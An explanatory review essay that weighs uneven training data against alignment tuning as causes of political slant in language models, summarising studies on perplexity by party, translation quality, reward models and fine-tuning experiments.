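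*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, comes from state and public media. In English, the share was 0.19% of pages in 2025. It is higher in some small languages, at 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk, all from independent public media, and 7.8% in Belarusian, mostly from outlets that the government controls. The collection also has 1.53 million non-English pages from Hungarian outlets, all classed as controlled, and 2.34 million from Polish ones, 95% of them classed as independent.

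A model that learns about Hungarian politics from these pages will probably learn about the opposition from its opponents' descriptions. However, Li and colleagues counted outlets and did not analyze what the outlets wrote about each party. They also applied the 2025 classification to every year, which may be wrong for earlier years if a new government has since changed how a broadcaster works.

When publishers block the software that collects training text, the balance of that text can change quickly. Within the English state and public media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the last jump to independent publishers opting out. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examines whether blocking varies with a website's politics. It measures a site's politics by whether registered Democrats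 or Republicans shared its links, so the measure is of little use for distinguishing between the Dutch parties D66 and VVD.

The training data is also uneven across languages. About three quarters of the pretraining data for Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open models, is English text, and another large part is computer code. Text in all other languages makes up the rest.

### Measuring a model's surprise

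Lerner and Yvon (2026) could not inspect the models' training data, so in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* they measured how well the models predicted each party's own words. They argue that a fair model should predict every party's texts equally well.

A model gives each possible next fragment of text, or token, a probability. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, adds up its surprise at the tokens that actually came:

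NLL = sum over all tokens of [−log₂ P(token, given the tokens before it)]

The unit is bits. A token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 adds 3. Because every token adds something, long texts have a higher NLL than short ones. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the number of tokens, L:

perplexity = 2^(NLL / L)

Suppose the model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The NLL is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, and the perplexity is 2^(6/3) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

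Different models cut text into different tokens, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. Dividing by the number of characters, C, mostly solves this:

bits per character = NLL / C

If the three tokens contain 12 characters, the result is 0.5. Spelling can still distort comparisons between languages, since the same word can have different lengths, as with "puč" in Czech and "Putsch" in German. Lerner and Yvon therefore also divided by the number of characters in the English version when they had translations of the same text.

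The study covered five pairs of base and tuned models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 in two sizes, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The texts, in 37 languages, were election programmes since 2018 from the Manifesto Project, national parliamentary debates since 2022 from the ParlaMint collection, and European Parliament speeches from 2011.

Models predict words more easily when they have seen more context, so parties with longer texts would have looked more predictable for that reason alone. To correct for this, Lerner and Yvon sorted the programmes and debates by length and used the same number of texts of each length for every party in a language. If one party has 50 short texts and 10 long ones, and another has 20 short and 40 long, each keeps 20 short and 10 long. They also left out parties with fewer than 100 texts, which made the comparison more reliable but removed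 some of the parties most likely to be affected by a lack of training data.

### Social democrats first, nationalists last

The differences between parties were statistically significant in most languages. But with thousands of texts, even a trivial difference can be significant, and significance does not show which parties do badly.

To compare types of party, Lerner and Yvon used ten languages in which the Manifesto Project has texts from all five of its largest party families. For each language, they ranked the families by bits per character and scored them with a Borda count, from 0 points for the most surprising family to 4 for the most predictable. If a model were fair, every family would average 2.0 points across the ten languages.

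| Party family | Five base models | Five tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.8–2.2 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.6–1.9 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–2.6 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.7 | 0.4–0.8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the top and bottom of this table. If each language ranked the families at random, an average over ten languages would fall between about 1.1 and 2.9 roughly 95% of the time. With all ten models, the social democrats score above that range and the nationalists below it. The left and the liberals are close to the fair score. In *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, a French version of the study, Lerner and Yvon write that models also handle the radical left and the centre badly. The European Parliament speeches support that claim better than these programmes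 do.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the party families are. Nationalists would score 0 if their programmes were the most surprising in every language, whether the gap was slight or so large that models could barely predict the text.

Portugal gives a better idea of the size of the gaps, because both national datasets cover nine of its parties well. The table shows the average NLL in bits for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Debates and programmes differ in length, so only figures within a column are comparable.

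| Party | Debates | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Left Bloc (radical left) | 574 | 125 |
| Communist Party | 539 | 120 |
| Socialist Party (centre-left) | 521 | 117 |
| Social Democratic Party (centre-right) | 556 | 126 |
| Livre (green left) | 598 | 122 |
| PAN (animal rights and environment) | 570 | 113 |
| CDS (Christian democrats) | 596 | 124 |
| Liberal Initiative | 579 | 127 |
| Chega (far right) | 592 | 141 |

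Lerner and Yvon write that the Left Bloc and Chega have the highest scores in both datasets and the Socialists the lowest. Their figures only partly support this. Chega's programme is the least predictable for all ten models, by a clear margin. In the debates, Livre is the least predictable party for seven models and Chega for the other three. The Left Bloc is never the least predictable party in either dataset. The Socialists are the most predictable party in the debates for six models, and the Communists for the other four. In the programmes, PAN is the most predictable party, or tied for most predictable, for every model.

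Training data can explain why models predict the Communists well despite their radical politics, since the party is over a century old and has left a long written record. But PAN is a small party that dates from 2009, and its programme is the easiest of all to predict. This may be because many people who have never heard of PAN write about animals and the environment, and a model can learn from their writing what such a programme usually contains.

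### The same pattern before and after tuning

Lerner and Yvon claim that alignment tuning hardly changes any of this. The European Parliament speeches are the best test of this claim because every sentence from each political group is available in all 21 languages. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B, along with translation scores from an earlier study, Lerner and Yvon (2025), *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*.

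| Political group | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, tuned | Translation, word overlap | Translation, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (radical left) | 19.6 | 35.1 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| S&D (social democrats) | 17.4 | 31.0 | 4.99 | 5.72 |
| Greens/EFA | 20.4 | 36.9 | 3.70 | 1.63 |
| ALDE (liberals) | 19.4 | 35.0 | 4.98 | 4.51 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 17.2 | 30.5 | 5.17 | 6.72 |
| ECR (conservative, Eurosceptic) | 20.7 | 37.5 | 3.23 | 3.20 |
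| EFD (Eurosceptic right) | 17.8 | 31.8 | 3.06 | 4.49 |
| Non-attached members | 21.3 | 39.2 | 1.45 | 0.79 |

Tuning made every group's speeches more surprising to the models, because it trains a model to answer users instead of continuing documents. But it left the groups in almost the same positions relative to one another. Lerner and Yvon report a correlation of 0.99 between perplexity before and after tuning. Their graph combines four models, which can create a correlation that no single model has. But when calculated from their figures for each model separately, the correlation is still at least 0.998 for those four, and 0.97 for Gemma, which they left off the graph.

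A correlation can't show that tuning changed nothing, because it would stay just as high if tuning doubled every gap. In Gemma's base model, perplexity was 24% higher for the non-attached members than for the EPP, and after tuning it was 37% higher. Gemma's ranking of the Portuguese parties also changed, with the Socialists falling from second most predictable to fourth in the debates. The other four models changed less.

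EFD's results are hard to explain by group size alone. After the 2009 election, EFD had just over 30 of the 736 seats and ALDE had 84, yet all ten models predicted EFD's speeches better than ALDE's and nearly as well as those of the two biggest groups. The use of English does not easily explain this either. The UK Independence Party was one of EFD's main members, but the British Conservatives dominated ECR, and ECR's speeches were among the hardest to predict.

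Seats may be a poor measure of how much text like a group's own appears in the training data. Clips and transcripts of the UK Independence Party's leader, Nigel Farage, circulated widely online, so models could have been trained on more text like EFD's than its seats would suggest. This is a reasonable guess, but if the amount of text is inferred from how well models predict a party, no result could count against the training-data explanation. Testing it requires measuring the text first, and Lerner and Yvon had no access to the training data.

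### From prediction to translation

Perplexity matters more if it affects something people use, such as translation. In the earlier study, Lerner and Yvon had the five tuned models translate 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches across all 420 ordered pairs of 21 languages. They scored the translations twice, once by how much the wording overlapped with the official translation and once with COMET, a model that estimates translation quality. For each language pair, they ranked the eight groups from 0 points for the worst to 7 for the best, so each group would average 3.5 if the model were fair.

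On both measures, all five models produced the best translations for the EPP, the S&D and ALDE, and the worst for the radical left and the non-attached members. The Greens scored about average on word overlap but near the bottom on COMET. The differences were smaller than the rankings suggest. When Llama 3.1 70B translated into English, the S&D averaged 41.6 out of 100 on word overlap and the radical left 39.8. The gap was wider for translations into German, where ECR scored 26.0 and the non-attached members 22.3.

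Some groups may talk about subjects that are harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon used parliamentary committees as a stand-in for topic and found that a speaker's group still made a difference in most language pairs. When they ran a similar check on the language members had originally spoken, the group still made a significant difference to COMET scores in nearly all pairs, but with Qwen3 4B it affected word overlap in only 179 of 420. All of these scores come from software, and Lerner and Yvon recommend confirming them with human judges before anyone acts on them.

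The later study found that groups with higher perplexity generally got worse translations. Correlations between perplexity and translation quality ranged from −0.26 to −0.88 when the model had only the translated text, and from −0.52 to −0.95 when it also had the original. The second range is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that assigns the official translation a low probability given the original is almost by definition bad at producing it.

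The first range is fairer evidence, but each correlation rests on only eight groups, so it has to reach about 0.74 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Only six of the 20 correlations do, all from the two Qwen models. All 20 are negative, which is encouraging, but the ten models judged the same eight groups, so their results are not independent. ECR and EFD also don't fit the pattern, because ECR's speeches were much more surprising than EFD's but the two groups got translations of roughly similar quality.

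### Predictable prose and known positions

Even if perplexity correlated perfectly with translation quality, that would not show how well it measures party knowledge. A model can predict the phrase "hard-working families" without being able to identify what the party would do about child benefit. It can also describe a party's asylum policy accurately but assign low probability to a speaker's jokes and insults.

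The same point makes equal perplexity a doubtful standard of fairness. Some politicians read out prepared statements full of standard phrases, and others improvise. A model trained on equal amounts of both would still predict the improvised speech less accurately. Lerner and Yvon checked the effect of topic on translation, but not the effect of style on perplexity. One way to test the effect of style would be to train a small model on equal amounts of text from every party. If the nationalists' text still had the highest perplexity, the cause would have to be the way they write.

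Differences in perplexity also don't match the other ways in which models treat parties unevenly. In the Wahl-O-Mat tests, models agreed with the Greens more than with almost any other party, yet the speeches of the European Greens had some of the highest perplexity. Nationalist programmes were the least predictable, but Dutch chatbots recommended the PVV far too often, and Gemini did the same with the AfD. GPT-4o predicted the votes of the European far right better than those of the centre-right. These results come from different models, so some of the mismatch may be accidental. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single shortage of text makes a party harder to predict, less well known and less favoured.

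The training-data explanation fits the evidence better if it separates text by a party from text about it. Journalists write constantly about the radical right, which would teach a model what these parties want and make them easy to recommend. The parties themselves may have written much less of the text on the web. The wording of their programmes would then remain hard for the model to predict, even though it had learned the content. However, this version of the explanation requires counting the two kinds of text separately for every party.

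Lerner and Yvon give good evidence that differences in predictability arise in pretraining, but their results about tuning don't settle where slant comes from. Tuning changes how a model answers users, and that change is unlikely to show in how well the model predicts a speech from 2011. A model could keep the differences in predictability and still learn during tuning to refuse, hedge or take sides.

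### Left and right in the training text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the training text of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose collections do not overlap. The researchers sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining collection and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% were neutral. Among the rest, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. OLMo's tuning data contained less political content but leaned further left, with ratios of 6.3 to 1 among the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

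They then compared the text with the models' opinions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they scored the training text as:

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

A score of 1 means that every document taking a side is in favour, and −1 means that every one is against. The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, each worded in many different ways. The models' stances correlated with those in the documents at 0.88 on average. OLMo's correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 before tuning and rose only to between 0.93 and 0.96 afterwards. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers.

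This is the best direct evidence that models' opinions resemble their training text. It is harder to show that the text causes those opinions, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. The training collections correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's opinions would probably match Pythia's training text nearly as well as its own. Any other influence that pushes all models in the same direction would produce a similar result.

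The study also covers only English text, and Ceron and colleagues chose their labelling method by testing it on articles from American news sites. The topics in the political documents included guns, net neutrality and farming in California. A surplus of left-leaning text could help explain why models agree with GroenLinks-PvdA more than with the VVD, but it can't explain why they confuse the CDA with the PVV, or why they recommend the SPD when they should recommend Die Linke. The parties in each of those last two pairs are on the same side of a left-right count.

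### Adding text and measuring the change

A causal test requires changing a model's training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 2 13B, an older model trained on little Chinese text. They further pretrained copies of the model, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every copy the same standard tuning in English.

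Every kind of Chinese text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions, and the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Since the tuning was the same for every copy, the difference must have come from the articles. Pretraining text can therefore create slant towards a ruling party, and later tuning does not necessarily remove it.

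It is less certain how far this applies to a normal mix of training data, because text that a model is trained on at the end of pretraining may have more influence than the same text scattered among billions of other pages. But text that is a small share of a whole collection can make up much more of the material on one subject. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection to state-coordinated news, but the share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. They also compared 37 countries and found that commercial models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though other differences between those countries could contribute.

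China does not have competing parties as the Netherlands and Germany do, and none of these experiments added text about one party while holding the text about its rivals constant. Still, the result suggests that a shortage of text won't always make a model describe a party less favorably. Newspapers and opponents write most of the training text about the PVV or the AfD. For a party that few people discuss, much of the available text may come from its own website, so a model could have little information about the party and still describe it in flattering terms.

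## The case that alignment tuning explains the asymmetry

A base model can continue a speech by a socialist, a Christian democrat or a nationalist because its pretraining text includes all three. Alignment tuning turns it into a single assistant that answers everybody in much the same voice. On this view, slant comes from that tuning, because the example answers and ratings used to train the model to give good answers also train it to favor certain political opinions.

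Alignment tuning could explain why models from rival companies lean the same way. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) mentions that some developers tuned their models on text written by ChatGPT, so those models may have copied its opinions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims that the aims of alignment overlap with left-wing values, which would make a left-wing lean unavoidable whoever rated the answers. But even that overlap would not be enough to predict whether a model sides with the Greens, the SPD or the Left.

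### How tuning can change a stance

Alignment tuning can bias a model most directly through example answers. If every example about a wealth tax supports it, the model learns to give answers that support it. Lerner and Yvon call it trivial to train a model to give a chosen answer to a chosen question. Developers collect examples in bulk, so they can introduce a bias without intending to. OLMo's example answers lean strongly left, which may have been unintended.

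Preference ratings usually work through a second model, called a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score, r. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula for the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%. Developers then use these scores to train the language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

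tuned probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × r) / Z

Here β sets how much the scores matter, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model supports and opposes a wealth tax equally often, and the supportive answer scores one point higher. The tuned model then supports the tax 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed opinion in the model.

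Developers can also write down the character they want a model to have and reward answers that fit the description, as Anthropic does with Claude.

Tuning on American topics could change how closely a model's answers match the positions of foreign parties, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for every subject and language. A model that learns to discuss abortion and gun control like an American progressive may also discuss nuclear power like one. Its answers would then match the German Greens' positions more often, even if the tuning data never mentioned Germany.

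### Whose opinions tuned models share

The best-known early evidence is American. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans:

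alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and the distance is how many steps the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options and the model always chose the second, that question would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The table shows the scores by political ideology for four of OpenAI's models.

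| Model | Very conservative | Conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.791 |
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.711 |

The base models matched moderates best, and the two tuned models matched liberals best. The tuned models also moved towards the views of richer and better-educated Americans. But the gap between liberals and conservatives was small, at 0.038 even for text-davinci-003. This model also matched every group worse than davinci did, which was a bigger change. It typically gave one option a probability of more than 99%, while the people in any group disagree with one another. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the company's base models, so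 tuning does not always have this effect.

The high scores for base models are less impressive than they look. The very small model ada matched all five groups better than any other model did, but probably not because it represented American opinion well. Ada may have spread its answers fairly evenly over the options, and a model that does this is never far from any group.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the tuned models best matched groups resembling the raters in an earlier OpenAI project, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. They caution that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. Few such raters are likely to have had firm opinions about D66 or the CDU/CSU, so any effect on those parties would have been indirect.

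### Base models near the centre

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned models from three open families, Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 11 models. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and a joint questionnaire of the European and World Values surveys. They wrote each statement in three versions, one of which reversed its political meaning, and presented each version with ten introductions. Three runs produced 88,110 answers, most of them in free text, which a classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement and neutral.

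For each side of politics, they subtracted the share of statements a model disagreed with from the share it agreed with. The overall score was:

bias = (right-wing score − left-wing score) / 2

The bias score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10% has a left-wing score of 0.6. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right-wing score is −0.2, and its bias is (−0.2 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.4.

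The base models all scored around 0, and the tuned models were further left in all three families. Even the most slanted models were only about halfway to the left end of the scale. GPT-4 was close to the centre despite its tuning, which counts against the idea that alignment always produces a strong lean.

However, a model can score 0 by agreeing with everything or by answering at random. The base version of Llama 2 7B appeared moderately left-wing with one introduction and strongly right-wing with another. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier's confidence was low, and they discarded more from the base models than from the tuned ones.

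### Why base models are hard to survey

These problems extend beyond one study. Labat and colleagues, who asked each question in thousands of versions, concluded that surveys cannot measure the bias of base models because the models' answers vary too much with the wording. A base model predicts what text comes next, and many different people could have written the answer that follows a survey question. A small change in wording can suggest a different kind of writer.

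Inconsistent answers can hide a lean. Suppose the wording of a prompt keeps a base model from treating it as a question 60% of the time, and the model then answers at random. In the other 40% of cases, it gives the left-wing answer 70% of the time. It will then give the left-wing answer only 58% of the time overall (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50%). Tuning that only taught the model to answer questions would raise this to 70%, so a researcher would see a 12-point shift to the left even though the tuning had no political content. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* raises this possibility for its own results, in which base models had no clear lean but often gave incoherent answers.

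It may be better to have base models write text and then measure its tone. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) measured the tone of answers about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B. The table shows how much more favourable the answers were to Biden than to Trump.

| Type of question | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.127 | 0.184 |
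| Positive aspects of the candidates' policies | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Negative aspects of their policies | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models already leaned towards Biden, and the tuned models leaned further on all three types of question. On neutral questions, the base models' lean was 69% as large as the tuned models', so tuning would explain less than a third of the tuned models' lean. On questions about negative aspects, it was 10% as large. This suggests that pretraining and tuning both contribute, in proportions that depend on the type of question. However, the comparison covers two American candidates, so it gives little idea of what would happen with nine Portuguese parties.

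### What reward models prefer

Testing reward models directly avoids some of these difficulties, because they score any text they are given. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-wing statements higher on average. The gap was especially large on climate change and animal rights, but on taxation the models scored the right-wing statements higher.

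Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia base model and four collections of facts, on subjects such as science and everyday life. Very little of this material was political, and they removed the political content they found. Eleven of the 12 combinations of model size and collection still favoured left-wing statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

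This result supports both explanations. It shows that tuning without any political purpose can produce a lean. But the model can hardly have learned that lean from facts about chemistry, so it probably drew on associations between truth and politics in its pretraining text. Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple wording patterns could be responsible instead, and found little sign of this except in the collection they generated with language models.

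Elle found a different pattern in seven open reward models, including UltraRM, which Fulay and colleagues had also tested. On Pew survey questions, the models best matched people from the American South with little formal education, who are not an obviously left-wing group. The difference may come from Elle's method, which turned the scores for each option into probabilities and compared them with the spread of opinion in each group. As with ada, a reward model that scores all the options similarly will match groups whose members disagree, and indeed people with more extreme ideologies were among the worst matched. The two studies need not contradict each other, but it is too simple to say that reward models are liberal.

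A reward model also reflects more than its raters' preferences. Developers normally build it from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's values. One developer had used the same preference data to build reward models from Llama and from Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored variants of "freedom" highest, while the Gemma version favored variants of "love".

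To see how long such differences last, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed with more data, but overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A gap between Qwen and the other two remained even then. Developers had already tuned the models these experiments started from, which could have caused the differences, but the pretrained versions differed in the same way.

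The study shows that pretraining can affect a tuned model both through the base probability in the formula above and through the reward model's scores. A left-leaning reward model is therefore weak evidence that its raters were left-wing. The study doesn't show that reward models inherit support for the SPD or the FDP, because preferring freedom to love is not a party position.

### From English to other languages

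Direct experiments give stronger evidence that tuning can change a stance. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2026) first tested 15 multilingual models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. It kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable. Their answers differed little between languages overall, although those in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than those in English.

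They then trained two of the models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, to lean further left or right. The study calls the original models "unaligned", but both had already gone through their developers' ordinary tuning, so the study did not compare base models with tuned ones. The training material came from English-language election programmes that the Manifesto Project had coded. Each version received 20,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For the left-wing version, the preferred answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones, and for the right-wing version this was reversed.

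On most issues, both models moved in the intended direction in all five languages, by similar amounts. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing Llama's answers on the welfare state. The shifts to the right were larger, because the models had started on the left. The training changed the models' writing less than their questionnaire answers. When Weeber and colleagues asked for short opinionated summaries, nearly all the versions still leaned left, including those trained to lean right, though these leaned left the least.

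The five languages are all well represented online, so the result may not apply to others. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average stances from −2.49 in Portuguese to 1.22 in Northern Sotho, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Its estimates for Weeber and colleagues' five languages have overlapping margins of error, so the two studies are compatible. But Portuguese differed clearly from Spanish, which suggests that even closely related languages can diverge. Companies may also tune models less thoroughly in some languages than in others. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that this work is expensive and that the returns probably vary by language market.

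### From country music to the AfD

Ordinary tuning data contain far fewer political statements than those 20,000 examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether less obviously political material could have a similar effect. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with left-wing, right-wing or balanced answers in dry academic prose. They trained other copies on the same content in the style of a chatbot. Others were trained on 100 conversations about music, with a preference for country in the right-coded answers and for pop, indie and hip-hop in the left-coded ones. The economics answers did not mention parties or politicians, and the music answers did not mention politics at all.

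Each copy then answered in German the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from the 2021 German election. The table shows each copy's percentage agreement with each party. An answer received half credit when either the copy or the party, but not both, was neutral.

| Extra training | The Left | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
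| Left-wing economics, academic | 92.7 | 90.1 | 70.5 | 27.1 | 40.2 | 17.9 |
| Balanced economics, academic | 68.9 | 77.8 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 34.1 |
| Right-wing economics, academic | 65.9 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 33.7 |
| Right-wing economics, chatbot style | 44.4 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 76.6 | 49.7 |
| Right-coded music | 10.0 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 74.2 | 65.2 | 88.8 |

This is the best evidence that tuning can change how a model relates to parties the tuning examples never mentioned. Tuning a model on right-wing economic views in a chatbot's style made the free-market FDP its closest party, which makes sense. Tuning it to express a taste for country music led to the AfD instead. Graham and colleagues think that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers and then answers other questions as that person would. If so, it applied an American stereotype to German politics.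 The tuning examples did not explain that stereotype, so even here the effect of tuning must have depended on what the model had learned in pretraining.

The balanced answers also moved the model to the right, almost as far as the right-wing answers in the same academic style. A developer who tries to be neutral can therefore still change which parties a model agrees with. A dataset of 50 answers to workplace questions, written like advice from a human resources consultant, moved the model left on unrelated topics about 90% as far as left-wing economics did.

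Real tuning is much more varied than this. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general chatbot data, the left-wing version kept about half of its shift on other topics, and the right-wing version still differed significantly from the original on only two of ten topics. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 3, where the balanced economics answers moved the model further right than the right-wing ones did. The experiments show that tuning could have produced the lean of today's chatbots, but they cannot explain why GPT-4.1 already agreed most with the Greens before this training.

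### "Conservative nor liberal"

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits that the company trains into Claude. One is to answer so that someone could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to present different perspectives on subjects such as abortion, gun control and political parties without taking sides. Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024 by rewarding answers that come closer to them.

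"Conservative" and "liberal" are opposites in American politics but not in the Netherlands, where the VVD is both. A model could also satisfy the trait and still side consistently with one party. If it always agreed with the ChristenUnie, for example, its views on abortion and immigration would not fit either American label.

A milder effect may have occurred in Switzerland, where Barmettler found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals, both on the Smartvote questionnaire and in the referendums. American political labels fit this party badly, as its name shows. One result for one model can't show that the traits caused this agreement, and Anthropic gives no figures for how much the traits change Claude's answers. Anthropic's own test of political bias also concentrated on American politics.

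The trait about parties probably affects voting advice more visibly. Claude refused to recommend a party in nearly all of the Spanish test, as one would expect if its developers had rewarded it for not taking sides.

### Changing the stance of a finished model

Researchers can also move a model's stance without retraining it. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested seven open tuned models in 14 languages on the Political Compass Test, with 11 wordings of each statement. Larger models were consistently further towards the libertarian left. The researchers then changed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. The general method is to average the activations separately for examples of two opposing positions, then use the difference between the averages to push the model towards one of them.

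This reliably shifted answers towards other ideological positions in several languages. A lean is therefore not a permanent result of pretraining, and developers could in principle correct it afterwards. But the experiment is weak evidence about where the lean came from, because the same kind of intervention could shift a lean acquired in either pretraining or alignment tuning.

### Stance and small parties

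None of these experiments explains why chatbots get small parties wrong. A lean to the left, whether it comes from tuning or training text, can't explain why chatbots confuse parties on the same side of politics.

Tuning could still affect how a model responds when it lacks information. If raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to name a familiar party instead of expressing uncertainty about a small one. This would fit the large differences in how often models declined to place Japanese and South Korean parties.

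Tuning might also make a model worse at reporting parties' positions, but the experiments on stance did not test this. Graham and colleagues confirmed that nearly all of their models still solved school mathematics problems about as well as before, but they did not ask the version that agreed with the AfD what the Greens or the SPD wanted.

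## Comparisons that can tell the two explanations apart

Training data and alignment tuning both shape a finished model, so a difference in how it treats two parties could come from either. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five such changes if that explanation alone accounts for the difference.

| What changes | If uneven training data is the cause | If alignment tuning is the cause |
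|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | Results follow what people have written in that language | Results stay similar, unless the developer tuned the languages differently |
| Developer's country | Results stay similar if companies collect similar text | Results follow the developer's raters and rules |
| Party's name, hidden or replaced | Differences shrink, because the model learned its associations with the name | Differences shrink only if tuning taught the model to handle that party differently |
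| Facts supplied in the prompt | Errors about little-known parties shrink | A preference for certain parties remains |
| Stage of training | The base model already shows the difference | The difference appears or grows after tuning |

### Prompt language and developer

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compares the effects of language and developer by giving English and Chinese prompts to two American models and two Chinese ones. The prompts cover 30 issues about China taken from American news sites, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and 30 issues about the United States taken from Chinese news sites, such as policy on gun violence. Lim and Röttger combined each issue with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as for a letter or a report outline, in three framings and both languages, which produced 36,000 prompts for each model.

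Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each response as favourable, neutral, critical or a refusal. Lim and Röttger chose it because its labels best matched human labels for 500 of the responses. The table shows the percentage of favourable responses minus the percentage of critical ones.

| Model | Chinese issues, in English | Chinese issues, in Chinese | American issues, in English | American issues, in Chinese |
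|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

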